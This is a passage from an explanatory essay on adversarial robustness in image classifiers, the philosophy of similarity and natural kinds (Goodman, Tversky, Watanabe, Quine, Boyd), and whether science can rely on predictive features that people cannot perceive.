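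This is compatible with the evidence that robust networks are good at designing pictures that control IT neurons. Those experiments tested how a neuron's response changes when a picture changes, while Qian and colleagues tested which unaltered pictures are clear examples of their class, and a network can do well on one test and badly on the other. The figure of 0.57 also comes from a single pair of monkeys, and the researchers warn against assuming that the results apply to people, since the objects may not matter to monkeys in the same way.

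Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared the accuracy of 118 networks under attack with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to brain recordings or human behaviour. The average score for similarity to the brain explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and the average for similarity to human behaviour explained about 7% at the smallest attack limit. At the two larger limits, scores on many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

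Some benchmarks predicted robustness well, particularly those of texture and shape. One test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks that classified these pictures by shape, as people usually do, tended to be more robust. But Feather and colleagues found that training networks to depend less on texture did not make their metamers any easier for people to recognise, so relying on shape is not enough to give a network human-like categories.

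### What robustness leaves open

The prediction fails in its simple form because robustness and human-like categories are different requirements. Feather and colleagues explain that a fully robust network labels as "dog" every picture that people cannot tell apart from a given photograph of a dog. For its categories to be human-like, the pictures it treats as equivalent to that photograph must also look like dogs to people. A perfectly robust network can still label some kinds of noise "dog".

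Adversarial training also directly constrains a network only near the training photographs. The pictures that Reznik and colleagues generated did not have to be near any photograph. People still sorted them consistently, but the limit of 4/255 does not determine how a network should label them. Adversarial training can therefore remove many patterns that people do not use and leave others that small changes cannot reverse. Because some robust features are also outside human similarity, "non-robust" does not mean the same thing as "outside human similarity".

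Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much a network accepts that people would not. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned a class a probability above 90%. After collecting many such pictures, they estimated the number of dimensions along which the pictures varied:

dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

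λᵢ is the variance in the i-th independent direction. If the pictures vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the dimension is k. Natural CIFAR-10 pictures of one class had a dimension of about 10. The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, and about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks tested.

Nearly all the pictures looked like noise. The exceptions all came from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In one network, the pictures for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable, and those classes had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80.

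The figure for standard networks is partly another measure of their vulnerability to small changes. If a tiny change to random noise can make a network confident, the resulting images are still almost entirely noise and so vary in nearly every direction. The comparison with natural pictures is also uneven, because people would recognise many drawings and distorted pictures that are not in CIFAR-10. But robust networks do differ from people in being confident about unrecognisable pictures, and Salvatore and colleagues found this even in the best of them.

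Training a network to model what pictures normally look like, as well as which label they have, might help it sort images more as people do. Golan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by asking 60 people to rate how likely each picture was to contain each of ten classes. Over ordinary and controversial pictures together, a network with this combined training predicted the ratings best, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial pictures alone, the difference between it and those two was not significant. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

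## Is one notion of similarity more correct than another?

Researchers who compare classifiers with people usually treat human judgement as the standard, so when a network groups pictures differently, they conclude that it has failed to match human vision. Ilyas and colleagues were more guarded, since their phrase "a human-selected notion of similarity" allows for other notions. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether any of these notions is the right one.

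### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against relying on similarity in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). He argued that calling two things similar conveys very little unless one specifies how they are similar. For example, which suitcases at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. A spectator may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

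In another of Goodman's examples, one glass contains water, a second hydrochloric acid, and a third water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

Saying in what respect two things are similar removes the ambiguity but makes the word "similar" redundant. Goodman contrasts this with motion. "The train is moving" is incomplete until we say relative to what, and adding "relative to the station" completes it. But "these suitcases are similar in that both weigh 20 kilos" means only that both weigh 20 kilos. The shared weight explains why someone groups them together, and calling them similar doesn't explain anything more.

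Letters are a closer analogy to image classification. A handwritten "a" may look more like a "d" than like a capital "A", but readers group it with the capital. Goodman could find no respect in which all a's are alike, except that they are all a's. The labels in a training set similarly group pictures without specifying how they are alike, so a network can use any feature that predicts the labels.

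Goodman also denied that similarity explains how people make predictions. If a series of measurements falls on a straight line, we expect the next one to fall on it too, because it would then be like the others. But whatever the next value is, it will lie on some curve that passes through all the earlier points. The future will therefore always be like the past in some way, and knowing this doesn't help us predict it. Goodman suspected that our habits of prediction instead shape what we count as similar.

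Psychologists can measure similarity in the laboratory, at least for simple qualities such as pitch. Goodman accepted such measurements as a standard when many methods agree, but he thought that they create a measure of similarity instead of revealing one that was already there. Similarity is not obvious even for pitch, since middle C may seem more like the C an octave higher than like the D next to it, although the D is much closer in frequency. Reliable measures for every quality would still not give a fixed measure for whole objects, because people weight the qualities differently on different occasions. The same caution applies to distances that networks such as DreamSim learn from human judgements.

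### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that counting all the properties two things share cannot replace choosing the respects in which to compare them. Such a count makes an ugly duckling and a swan exactly as similar as two swans, so he called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

Given N objects that we can tell apart, a *predicate* is anything that is either true or false of each object, such as "is white". Two predicates count as one if they are true of exactly the same objects. Each predicate is then a list of N yes-or-no answers, one per object, so there are 2^N possible predicates.

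Now pick any two of the objects, a and b. A predicate that is true of both must have "yes" for a and "yes" for b, but it can have either answer for each of the other N − 2 objects. Therefore

number of predicates that a and b share = 2^(N−2)

The same reasoning shows that 2^(N−2) predicates are true of a but not b, and another 2^(N−2) are true of b but not a. The proof works for any two objects, so every pair has the same number of predicates in common and the same number not in common. Blumson expresses this as a proportion in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022). Exactly a third of the predicates that are true of at least one of the two objects are true of both.

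With three objects, we can list all the predicates. Suppose that one white swan is on the left bank of a river, and that another white swan and a grey duckling are on the right bank. There are 2³ = 8 predicates. One is true of none of the birds and three are true of a single bird each, so no pair shares any of those. The other four are:

| Predicate | Left swan | Right swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
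| is white | yes | yes | no |
| is on the right bank | no | yes | yes |
| is grey or on the left bank | yes | no | yes |
| is white or grey | yes | yes | yes |

Every pair shares 2^(3−2) = 2 predicates. Although both swans are white, the duckling shares as many predicates with each swan as the swans share with each other.

Whether a predicate such as "is grey or on the left bank" looks contrived depends partly on the words we start with. Imagine a language that has the word "zib" for birds that are grey or on the left bank, and no words for the banks. Its speakers would find "zib" simple, but would have to describe the birds on the right bank as "grey or not zib". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the theorem and Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue" as cases of a relativity that comes from logic and language.

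Some pairs become more alike than others only if we weight the predicates unequally. If being white counts three times as much as any other predicate, the two swans score 3 + 1 = 4 and the other pairs score 1 + 1 = 2. If being on the right bank counts three times as much instead, the right swan and the duckling become the most similar pair. Logic alone does not favour either choice. Goodman considered weighting properties by their importance, but objected that importance changes with every shift of context and interest.

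The ugly duckling theorem applies directly to pictures if any function counts as a feature, as it does for Ilyas and colleagues. In any finite collection of pictures, a photograph of a cat agrees with another cat photograph on exactly half of all possible yes-or-no features, and with a photograph of a dog on half of them too. The labels and the perturbation set make some features matter more than others. People supply both, so human judgement already influences which features count as useful, even before robustness is considered.

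### How people weight attributes

Psychologists have studied the weights that people use. When Tversky published *Features of Similarity* (1977), most theories represented objects as points in a space and treated dissimilarity as the distance between them. Such a distance must be the same in both directions and satisfy the *triangle inequality*, which means the distance from a to c can't be greater than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c.

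Tversky doubted that human judgements meet either condition. In his example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The example makes the triangle inequality implausible as a general rule, though it doesn't strictly refute it.

Tversky proposed the *contrast model*, which describes each object by a set of attributes. (He called them features, but they are attributes that people can notice or know about, such as size or political system.) If object a has the set of attributes A and object b has the set B, the similarity of a to b is

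S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the attributes that the two objects share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of attributes is to the person judging, and θ, α and β are weights that can change with the task.

In the model, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. Tversky assumed that when people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is greater than β. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the attributes North Korea and China share have a prominence of 5, those unique to North Korea 2, and those unique to China 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2, while China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2.

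In one of Tversky's experiments, 66 out of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first.

Phrasing does not fully explain the effect. In another experiment, 32 people saw two letters flash one after the other and said whether the letters were the same. One letter was a standard they knew in advance. They mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when its shape was part of the standard's, as F is part of E, but only 12.4% of the time when the standard's shape was part of the other letter's.

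No norm can reproduce the asymmetric similarity judgements in Tversky's experiments, because a norm gives a change the same size in both directions. But Tversky's objects differed much more than a picture and its adversarial copy do, so the experiments don't show how much this asymmetry matters for small perturbations.

Roger Shepard kept the idea of distance, but measured it in a psychological space instead of a physical one. In 1987 he proposed as a universal law that the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

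generalisation = e^(−k·d)

The constant k determines how quickly generalisation falls with psychological distance. Under the law, when distances along separate dimensions add up, their effects multiply. If a difference in shape alone reduces generalisation to 0.5 of its full strength and a difference in colour alone reduces it to 0.4, both together reduce it to 0.2. The law therefore describes how differences combine, but one has to know the psychological distances first, and they already reflect which differences matter to the person or animal.

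### Does the comparison settle the respects?

The contrast model also needs something to select the attributes in A and B. Tversky acknowledged this and described the list of attributes as the result of an earlier process that picks out what is relevant to the task. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that this selection provides most of the explanation. On their view, similarity is at least as much a result of people's categories as a reason for them, and people's theories about how things work help make those categories coherent.

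Research on expertise fits this view. Beginners in physics sort problems by surface appearance, while experts sort them by the principles needed to solve them. Even infants of 10 to 12 months switch from grouping containers by overall similarity to grouping them differently once they learn that a bottom helps to keep things in.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argued in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that similarity is flexible but not arbitrary, because the act of comparing two things helps to determine, in a predictable way, the respects in which they are compared. They were replying to Goodman, whose view may seem right given how easily those respects can change.

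In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a shape that had three or four prongs depending on whether one counted a bump at the end. Students tended to say it had three prongs when they compared it with a clearly three-pronged shape, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. For each ambiguous drawing, an average of 15.75 descriptions matched the interpretation that the other drawing suggested, and 4.86 contradicted it.

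The other options in a choice can also change the respects in which people compare things. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. With Poland as an option, people noticed the division between communist and non-communist countries, which grouped Austria with Sweden, whereas with Norway they noticed geography, which grouped Austria with Hungary.

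Medin and colleagues compare similarity to two chameleons yoked together, each constraining what the other can become. They also think Goodman was wrong to reduce the claim that two things are similar to the claim that they share one property. People usually mean that the two things are alike in several ways, and may also be suggesting that there are more likenesses to find. Someone who sees that an unfamiliar snake resembles a rattlesnake has a reason to keep away from it, even without knowing whether it is venomous.

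Their reply does not restore a single scale of similarity, however, because judgments of similarity and difference are not always opposites. In one of their earlier experiments, people tended to choose the same drawing whether they were asked which of two was more similar to a target or which was more different from it. They gave more weight to relations between the parts when judging similarity, and more weight to the parts' own attributes when judging difference.

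The choice of wrong labels had a comparable effect when Dujmović and colleagues tested people on fooling images. These results cast doubt on the idea that people share a single standard for which pictures are alike. But they concern how people judge, so they leave open whether some judgements match the world better than others.

### Does nature favour some groupings?

Realists about kinds think that some ways of grouping things are objectively better because they match how the world is organised. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1969 that people are born with a "spacing" of qualities, a disposition to see some things as more alike than others, and that evolution shaped this disposition. If so, evolution helps explain why things that look alike to us often behave alike.

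In *Projectibility and Science*, Hatef (2024) objects that natural selection favours perceptions that help creatures survive, and these need not be the ones that reflect nature most accurately. Human perception also deals mainly with medium-sized objects. Science has often abandoned groupings based on perception. For example, colour played a large part in early classifications of the chemical elements, but the periodic table orders them by atomic number, which people cannot perceive. Hatef concludes that the similarities scientists define in their theories are a better guide to natural kinds than intuitive ones. This conclusion depends on scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it is, which needs its own defence.

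David Lewis held that objective resemblance depends on a small "elite" of natural properties, such as the mass and charge of particles, rather than on human perception. He thought that physics discovers these properties. They could supply the unequal weights that the ugly duckling theorem shows to be necessary.

But Blumson points out that ordinary objects do not usually resemble each other in fundamental physical properties. Two dogs may look alike, but not because their electrons have the same charge. A theory of everyday resemblance needs higher-level natural properties, and it is hard to say which ones qualify.

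The philosopher David Armstrong's rules for genuine properties show the difficulty. They allow two properties that occur together to be combined with "and", but never with "or". Suppose that being white and being on the left bank are both genuine properties. The left swan has both, so being white and on the left bank is a genuine property too. But "white" means the same as "white, or white and on the left bank", so whiteness is an "or" property, which the rules forbid. The rules are consistent only if each thing has just one property. Two different things then have nothing in common, so every pair is again equally similar, this time with zero similarity.

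Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and weight them. Logic places some limits on the weights. "Red and square" should count for at least as much as "red", and "red or green" for no more than "red". But logic can't explain why "red or orange" should count for more than "yellow or purple". Blumson's solution works whether the weights are Lewis's degrees of naturalness or Goodman's degrees of importance.

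Richard Boyd's account is less demanding. According to Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Boyd developed it partly because biological species do not seem to have essences, meaning properties that all and only their members share. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Tigers, for instance, have much in common because they share ancestors, interbreed and live under similar pressures. If we know an animal has some of the cluster's properties, we can predict that it probably has others.

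Critics think this is still too strict, because chemical elements don't seem to need a mechanism to hold their properties together. Matthew Slater requires only that the properties reliably occur together, whatever the cause. He compares such properties to three close friends who like going to the mall together, so seeing one there is a good sign that the others are there too.

Manolo Martínez replies with the example of a love triangle. Seeing one of the three people at the mall doesn't help you predict whether either of the others is there, but seeing two of them together is a good sign that the third is absent. Some patterns in pictures have this structure, such as the product of two pixel values that distinguished the altered 3s from the 7s.

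### Different groupings for different purposes

Pluralists deny that there has to be one best way of grouping things. Botanical taxonomists sort trees mainly by form, while landscape workers sort them by use, into street trees, flowering trees, ornamental trees and weed trees. Hatef takes differences like this as a sign that science moves beyond practical similarity. A pluralist would answer that the landscape workers are not mistaken about trees, and that the taxonomists' groups would be less useful to them.

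Our purposes can affect which grouping we choose without affecting how well it works. Valero identifies the naturalness of a kind with its *projectibility*, or how well facts about some members support predictions about others. Projectibility is a matter of degree. Knowing that something is a tiger supports far more predictions than knowing that someone discovered it on a Tuesday. Jade comes in two varieties, and many philosophers deny that it is a natural kind, but both varieties are hard enough to make good stone tools.

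Valero's account allows many kinds, since almost every category is at least slightly projectible. This fits well with pluralism, because different people need different predictions. But it does not make all groupings equal. If someone groups things by the day they were discovered, few predictions will succeed, whatever the purpose.

Hatef makes a related distinction between two ways in which a kind can depend on people. Scientists' interests influence which concepts they form, but quarks would exist even if nobody had thought of them. Money, in contrast, could not exist without people's attitudes. By analogy, people decide to label some photographs "cat", but once they have, they don't decide whether a faint pattern predicts that label.

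### Predictive patterns that people ignore

Suppose a faint pattern helps a network recognise cats in new photographs, but people never use it. Is the pattern a real similarity among cats, or just a trick that happens to work? These philosophers and psychologists were addressing other questions, so the answers below are mostly inferred from their views.

Goodman concluded only that similarity does not guide prediction, and that practice in predicting may shape what we count as similar. It seems to follow that photographs with the faint pattern are alike in one respect and photographs with the same visible shapes are alike in another. Neither the network's notion of similarity nor the person's is the correct one, though one may suit a given purpose better.

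Tversky, and separately Medin and colleagues, drew conclusions about human judgement, not about which properties are real. But their work suggests caution in saying that people "ignore" the pattern, because people might respond to it if asked a different question, just as side-by-side comparison revealed small biases in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues.

On Quine's view, people might overlook the pattern because noticing it never helped their ancestors, so their overlooking it wouldn't show that it is unreal. Hatef's argument that intuitive similarity is not the best guide to natural kinds supports the same conclusion. But Hatef would replace intuition with scientific theory, and a pattern that a network has found does not yet belong to any theory.

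Valero explicitly makes projectibility the only test of naturalness. By that test, the naturalness of the faint pattern would depend on how many further predictions it supports. If it predicts only the labels in one collection of photographs, it is closer to "discovered on a Tuesday" than to "tiger", however accurate the network is on that collection.

For Lewis and Boyd, the answer would probably depend on why the pattern correlates with the label. The pattern might come from the fine structure of fur, which the biology of cats keeps together with their other properties, or from the phone camera, as in the earlier example of pets and wild animals. Both patterns could be useful and non-robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, but only the first would belong to Boyd's cluster of cat properties. The division between robust and non-robust features therefore differs from the realists'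 division between natural and unnatural properties.

A pluralist could accept everything Boyd says about cats and still defend grouping photographs by camera trace for some purposes, such as identifying which ones came from phones, where the fur is irrelevant.

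## Can science rely on predictive features that people cannot perceive?

Suppose the faint pattern that helps a network recognise cats keeps predicting the right label in new collections of photographs. A zoologist might still hesitate to rely on it, because nobody can see it or say what it is. Buckner treats non-robust features as a case of an old philosophical puzzle about which properties we may use to predict new cases.

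### Goodman's new riddle of induction

Every green emerald people find supports the claim that all emeralds are green, so they expect the next one to be green. In 1955 Goodman invented a rival property. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. All emeralds examined so far are green, so they are all grue too. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but the grue claim predicts that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be blue.

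An obvious complaint is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in its definition. Goodman's answer was to imagine a language that has "grue" and a partner word, "bleen", in place of our two colour words:

| Object | Our word | Their word |
|---|---|---|
| Green, first examined before 2030 | green | grue |
| Green, first examined later | green | bleen |
| Blue, first examined before 2030 | blue | bleen |
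| Blue, first examined later | blue | grue |

Speakers of this language would find "green" artificial, because they would have to define it as "grue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, the philosophers Boge and de Regt compare switching between the two languages to changing coordinates in physics. Showing that one set of coordinates is the right one requires a further argument.

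Goodman called "green" projectible and "grue" not projectible. He explained the difference by *entrenchment*, meaning that people have used "green" in many past predictions and have never used "grue". This describes our habits but doesn't show that they are good ones. As Buckner points out, they might be an accident of history.

Grue is much like the artificial twin of a robust feature. The twin matches the feature on every picture that can occur and differs from it on pictures that cannot occur.

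The non-robust features that networks learn have better support than "grue". They have predicted the labels of pictures the networks had not seen, whereas "grue" has only passed tests that "green" also passes. But the new pictures mostly came from the same source as the training pictures, so these successes don't show how far beyond that source the features will work.

If evolution shaped our inborn sense of similarity, as Quine proposed, we have some reason to trust our preference for "green". But he expected mature sciences to "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal" and keep whichever properties their most successful theories use.

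### From Quine to neural networks

Buckner builds on both halves of Quine's answer:

1. People cannot recognise non-robust features, so our inborn sense of similarity does not pick them out. In Quine's sense, they are non-natural.
2. Evolution gives us a reason to trust natural features. It gives us no reason to think that predictions from non-natural ones will fail.
3. Quine himself expected science to replace natural features with whatever works better.
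4. So if non-natural features lead to better prediction and control, a follower of Quine should be willing to use them.

The first step is a little too strong, since adversarial changes slightly bias people's choices when they compare two pictures side by side. But the rest of the argument applies equally well to features that people barely respond to.

Buckner's main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and for decades scientists predicted the shape with models based on physical principles that people can understand. In 2018 Google DeepMind's network AlphaFold did better than the best of these models on 40 of 43 test proteins. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) reports that its successor, AlphaFold2, matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements in about two thirds of cases in a 2020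 contest.

Buckner speculates that AlphaFold's success may depend on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread along the whole amino-acid chain, and that these may resemble the non-robust features in images. If he is right, biologists have to decide whether their science should rely on such patterns.

### Artefacts can be useful and misleading

Predictive success alone doesn't show whether science can rely on a feature, because a pattern can predict well and still be a processing artefact. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn itself has changed its note. People who understand the effect can use it as evidence, as weather forecasters do when they measure the speed of approaching rain with radar.

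The *Gibbs phenomenon* is a mathematical example. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum of the first n waves is

Sₙ(x) = (4/π) · ( sin x + sin 3x / 3 + … + sin((2n − 1)x) / (2n − 1) )

This sum overshoots the signal just beside each jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower and moves it closer to the jump, but its peak stays at about 1.18, which is too high by 9% of the size of the jump. The overshoot therefore shows precisely where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. It could help someone time heartbeats from an electrical recording but seriously mislead someone who needs the voltage.

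Buckner also gives an example from his own life. While he was working in Germany, he had visual migraines only when he cycled through a particular forest, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but they were not part of the forest.

He therefore uses three stages to sort the features that networks learn. The first separates features that predict reliably from those that do not, which researchers can do by testing on new data. The second separates the predictive features that people can grasp from those they cannot. The third divides the features that people cannot grasp into artefacts and real patterns in the data that only a non-human perceiver can detect. The experiments with relabelled pictures help with the first two stages, but there is no standard test for the third.

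Buckner wants researchers to work out which networks and training methods produce which features. They can discard some kinds of feature early, such as Goh's containments, because the robust part of a containment predicts at least as well without the irrelevant pattern. For other artefacts, knowing the cause can lead to a remedy. For example, early image-generating networks often left a faint checkerboard pattern in their images. Researchers traced the pattern to the step size of one of the network's operations and how it interacted with the data, which allowed them to reduce it.

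### An artefact, or a sense that people lack?

Contrasts in a bird's plumage are not artefacts just because people cannot see them. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks uniformly dull to us may have strong contrasts for another bird. These contrasts may matter when that bird chooses a mate.

The same should apply to patterns that only some networks learn. Supervised networks, for instance, learned very little from the features of a contrastive network, although those features helped other contrastive networks classify ordinary pictures. This shows that the two kinds of network are sensitive to different features, but not whether either kind has found an artefact.

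With feathers, we can settle the question by measuring the reflected light with an instrument that works quite differently from a bird's eye. With pictures, we can go part of the way. Once a network is trained, each of its features is a fixed calculation on the pixels, and a calculation cannot add information about the label that the picture lacks:

I(y; f(x)) ≤ I(y; x)

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A feature that predicts the labels of new pictures has mutual information with those labels, so it must draw on something in the pictures, just as a lens flare depends on a real source of light. The feature can still be called an artefact, because that is a claim about where the pattern arose, which could be in a cat's fur, the camera, the software that shrank the photograph or the network's way of combining pixels.

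The answer can also depend on what someone wants to know. A lens flare is usually a flaw, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with them. Buckner uses this example to show that "artefact" often means an effect that nobody intended or wanted. In that sense, no one can sort features into artefacts and real patterns once and for all.

Buckner also suggests a causal test. Migraine medicine might have stopped the jagged shapes, but it would have changed nothing in the forest. If chemists could use a network's interaction fingerprints to make a protein fold in a chosen way, however, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprints are more than artefacts. He accepts that the test may be too strict for sciences where researchers cannot intervene on what they study.

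An adversarial attack on a photograph of a cat changes the network's answer by altering a pattern that people cannot see. The cat stays the same, so a successful attack shows only that the network uses the pattern. Photographing the same cats with another camera would reveal more about where the pattern comes from. If the pattern disappears, it came at least partly from the first camera.

### What agreement between networks can show

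Buckner's other test comes from sociology, where no single method is fully reliable. Researchers investigate the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up, a practice they call *triangulation*. Likewise, if many kinds of network learn the same feature from the same data, the feature is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

This is "robustness" in a different sense from the one in "non-robust feature". Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition that covers both. A target T is robust to changes in M if

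d( T, T after setting M to m ) ≤ α, for every m in D

D is the range of changes under consideration, d measures how much the target changes, and α is the largest acceptable change. For a non-robust feature, the target is the feature's correlation with the label, and M is the pixels. In triangulation, the target is the finding that the feature predicts the label, and M is the choice of network. This finding can be robust to the choice of network even if changes to the pixels easily disrupt the feature's correlation with the label.

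Freiesleben and Grote note that machine learning researchers seldom triangulate. They usually test a single model on varied data, and when they have several models, they tend to combine them for greater accuracy without looking for what the models have in common.

How much agreement is worth depends on how independent the networks are. For independent networks that all find a certain feature, the odds that it is a real pattern and not an artefact are

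odds after = odds before × Π P(network i finds it | real) / P(network i finds it | artefact)

where Π means that the ratios for all the networks are multiplied together. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that each network finds a real pattern 90% of the time and an artefact 20% of the time. Each ratio is then 4.5, and agreement among five independent networks multiplies the odds by 4.5⁵, or about 1,845. But if the five networks always find or miss a pattern together, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4.5, the same as the result from a single network.

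Buckner recognises that researchers do not know in advance what to vary, but there is now some evidence on this. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 network designs by how well attacks transfer between them. Changing the design affected transfer more than changing the starting parameters or the training settings. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that ResNets of different sizes largely ignore the same changes to a picture. Ten ResNets with different starting parameters are therefore far from being ten independent sources of evidence.

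Even a more varied group of networks would have a weakness if they all learned from the same photographs. Networks of any design can pick up the trace a camera leaves in the data. If they agree on a feature, that is good evidence that the feature is not a quirk of one network, but much weaker evidence that it is not an artefact of how people collected the photographs.

### Do robust networks converge?

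*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) reported that networks of different designs become more similar as they become more robust. The comparison had to account for the fact that networks can respond alike to the same images while using different features. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network that recognises cats by their eyes and another that recognises them by their ears. Because cats have both, the two networks will respond alike to almost every photograph of a cat.

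The researchers solved this with *image inversion*, the same kind of search that Ilyas and colleagues used to make their robustified pictures. The search starts from a picture of another class and adds only what the first network uses to recognise a cat. If it adds eyes, the network that relies on ears will not respond as it does to a cat. By this measure, standard networks of different designs had less in common than earlier comparisons suggested, but robust networks were much more alike. The researchers concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

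Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this claim with more datasets and four measures of similarity. One of the measures, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), is

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / ( ‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖ )

R and R′ contain the two networks' internal values, with one row per picture and each column shifted to average zero. The size ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if rotating and rescaling one network's values gives the other's. Another measure lists the ten pictures that each network treats as most similar to a given picture and counts how many are on both lists.

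On ImageNet, all four similarity measures rose with robustness, but the more robust networks agreed less often about the labels of ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10 and a smaller, 100-class version of ImageNet, only the measure based on neighbouring pictures rose reliably for ordinary photographs. On inverted pictures, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets.

The networks seem to disagree about labels because of the last layer, which turns the internal values into a label. By three of the four measures, the most robust ImageNet networks had more similar internal values for pictures they labelled differently than for pictures they labelled the same. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of these networks and trained only the new one, the networks agreed more often, but their accuracy fell.

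This agreement is of limited use to Buckner because it mainly concerns robust features, so it can't show that the non-robust ones are real. It may also result from adversarial training, in which people choose one set of perturbations that every network must learn to withstand. Qian and colleagues found that robust networks were much more similar to one another than to monkeys, so networks can converge on something that another visual system does not share.

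### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even without adversarial training and even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, because they think the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, finding the same feature in many large networks would be a reason to think that it is real.

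Later papers question what the networks have in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers an "Aristotelian" alternative. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, networks converge on which items are close neighbours, but their representations need not match as a whole. *What Converges* objects that the measures of neighbours and of the whole differed in the kind of structure they compared as well as in scale, so the comparison changed two things at once.

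*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models' internal representations were similar before the models reached a decision (CKA 0.875) but much less similar afterwards (CKA 0.274). This resembles the result for robust image classifiers, which had similar internal values but often gave different labels.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that networks could converge on a spurious correlation. Convergence also does not determine what an internal state represents. Suppose a state becomes active for cats and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent cats and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "cat, or fox at dusk" and always be right. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. As with "green" and "grue", past cases fit both descriptions, and more networks that respond the same way don't help decide between them. The paper suggests that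 a better account would consider how a system uses its representations in tasks.

The paper also offers a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. But a collection of photographs depends on cameras and people's choices about what to photograph, as well as on the cats in the pictures. A perfect model of the process that produced it would include the camera traces along with the fur.

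### Prediction without understanding

Even if a pattern is real, scientists may be unable to understand it. The philosopher Florian Boge sees this as a problem, while Buckner sees it more as an opportunity. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Boge describes the reverse case, the *Actually Smart Hans Problem*, in which a network succeeds because it has found features that hold across a vast dataset, but people have no concepts for them.

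Some experiments suggest that networks can find scientifically important quantities without being given them. In one, a network learned to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum, but had to compress the past motion into three numbers. Two of them matched the two physical constants that govern the motion, and the network hardly used the third. In another, researchers reweighted simulated particle collisions so that the data no longer contained information about a new particle's mass. A network that had been good at detecting the particle could then do no better than chance, although nobody had given it the mass directly.

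In both experiments, the researchers already knew which quantity to look for. They were able to interpret the pendulum network's numbers by plotting them against the known constants. For a quantity that no theory describes yet, they would not know what to compare the numbers with.

Boge thinks that such networks have *functional concept proxies* rather than concepts. These proxies play the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. Part of his evidence comes from adversarial examples. If a fugitive could get past a police officer with a tiny bit of make-up, we would doubt the officer's ability to recognise faces rather than suppose that the officer had an alien concept of a face.

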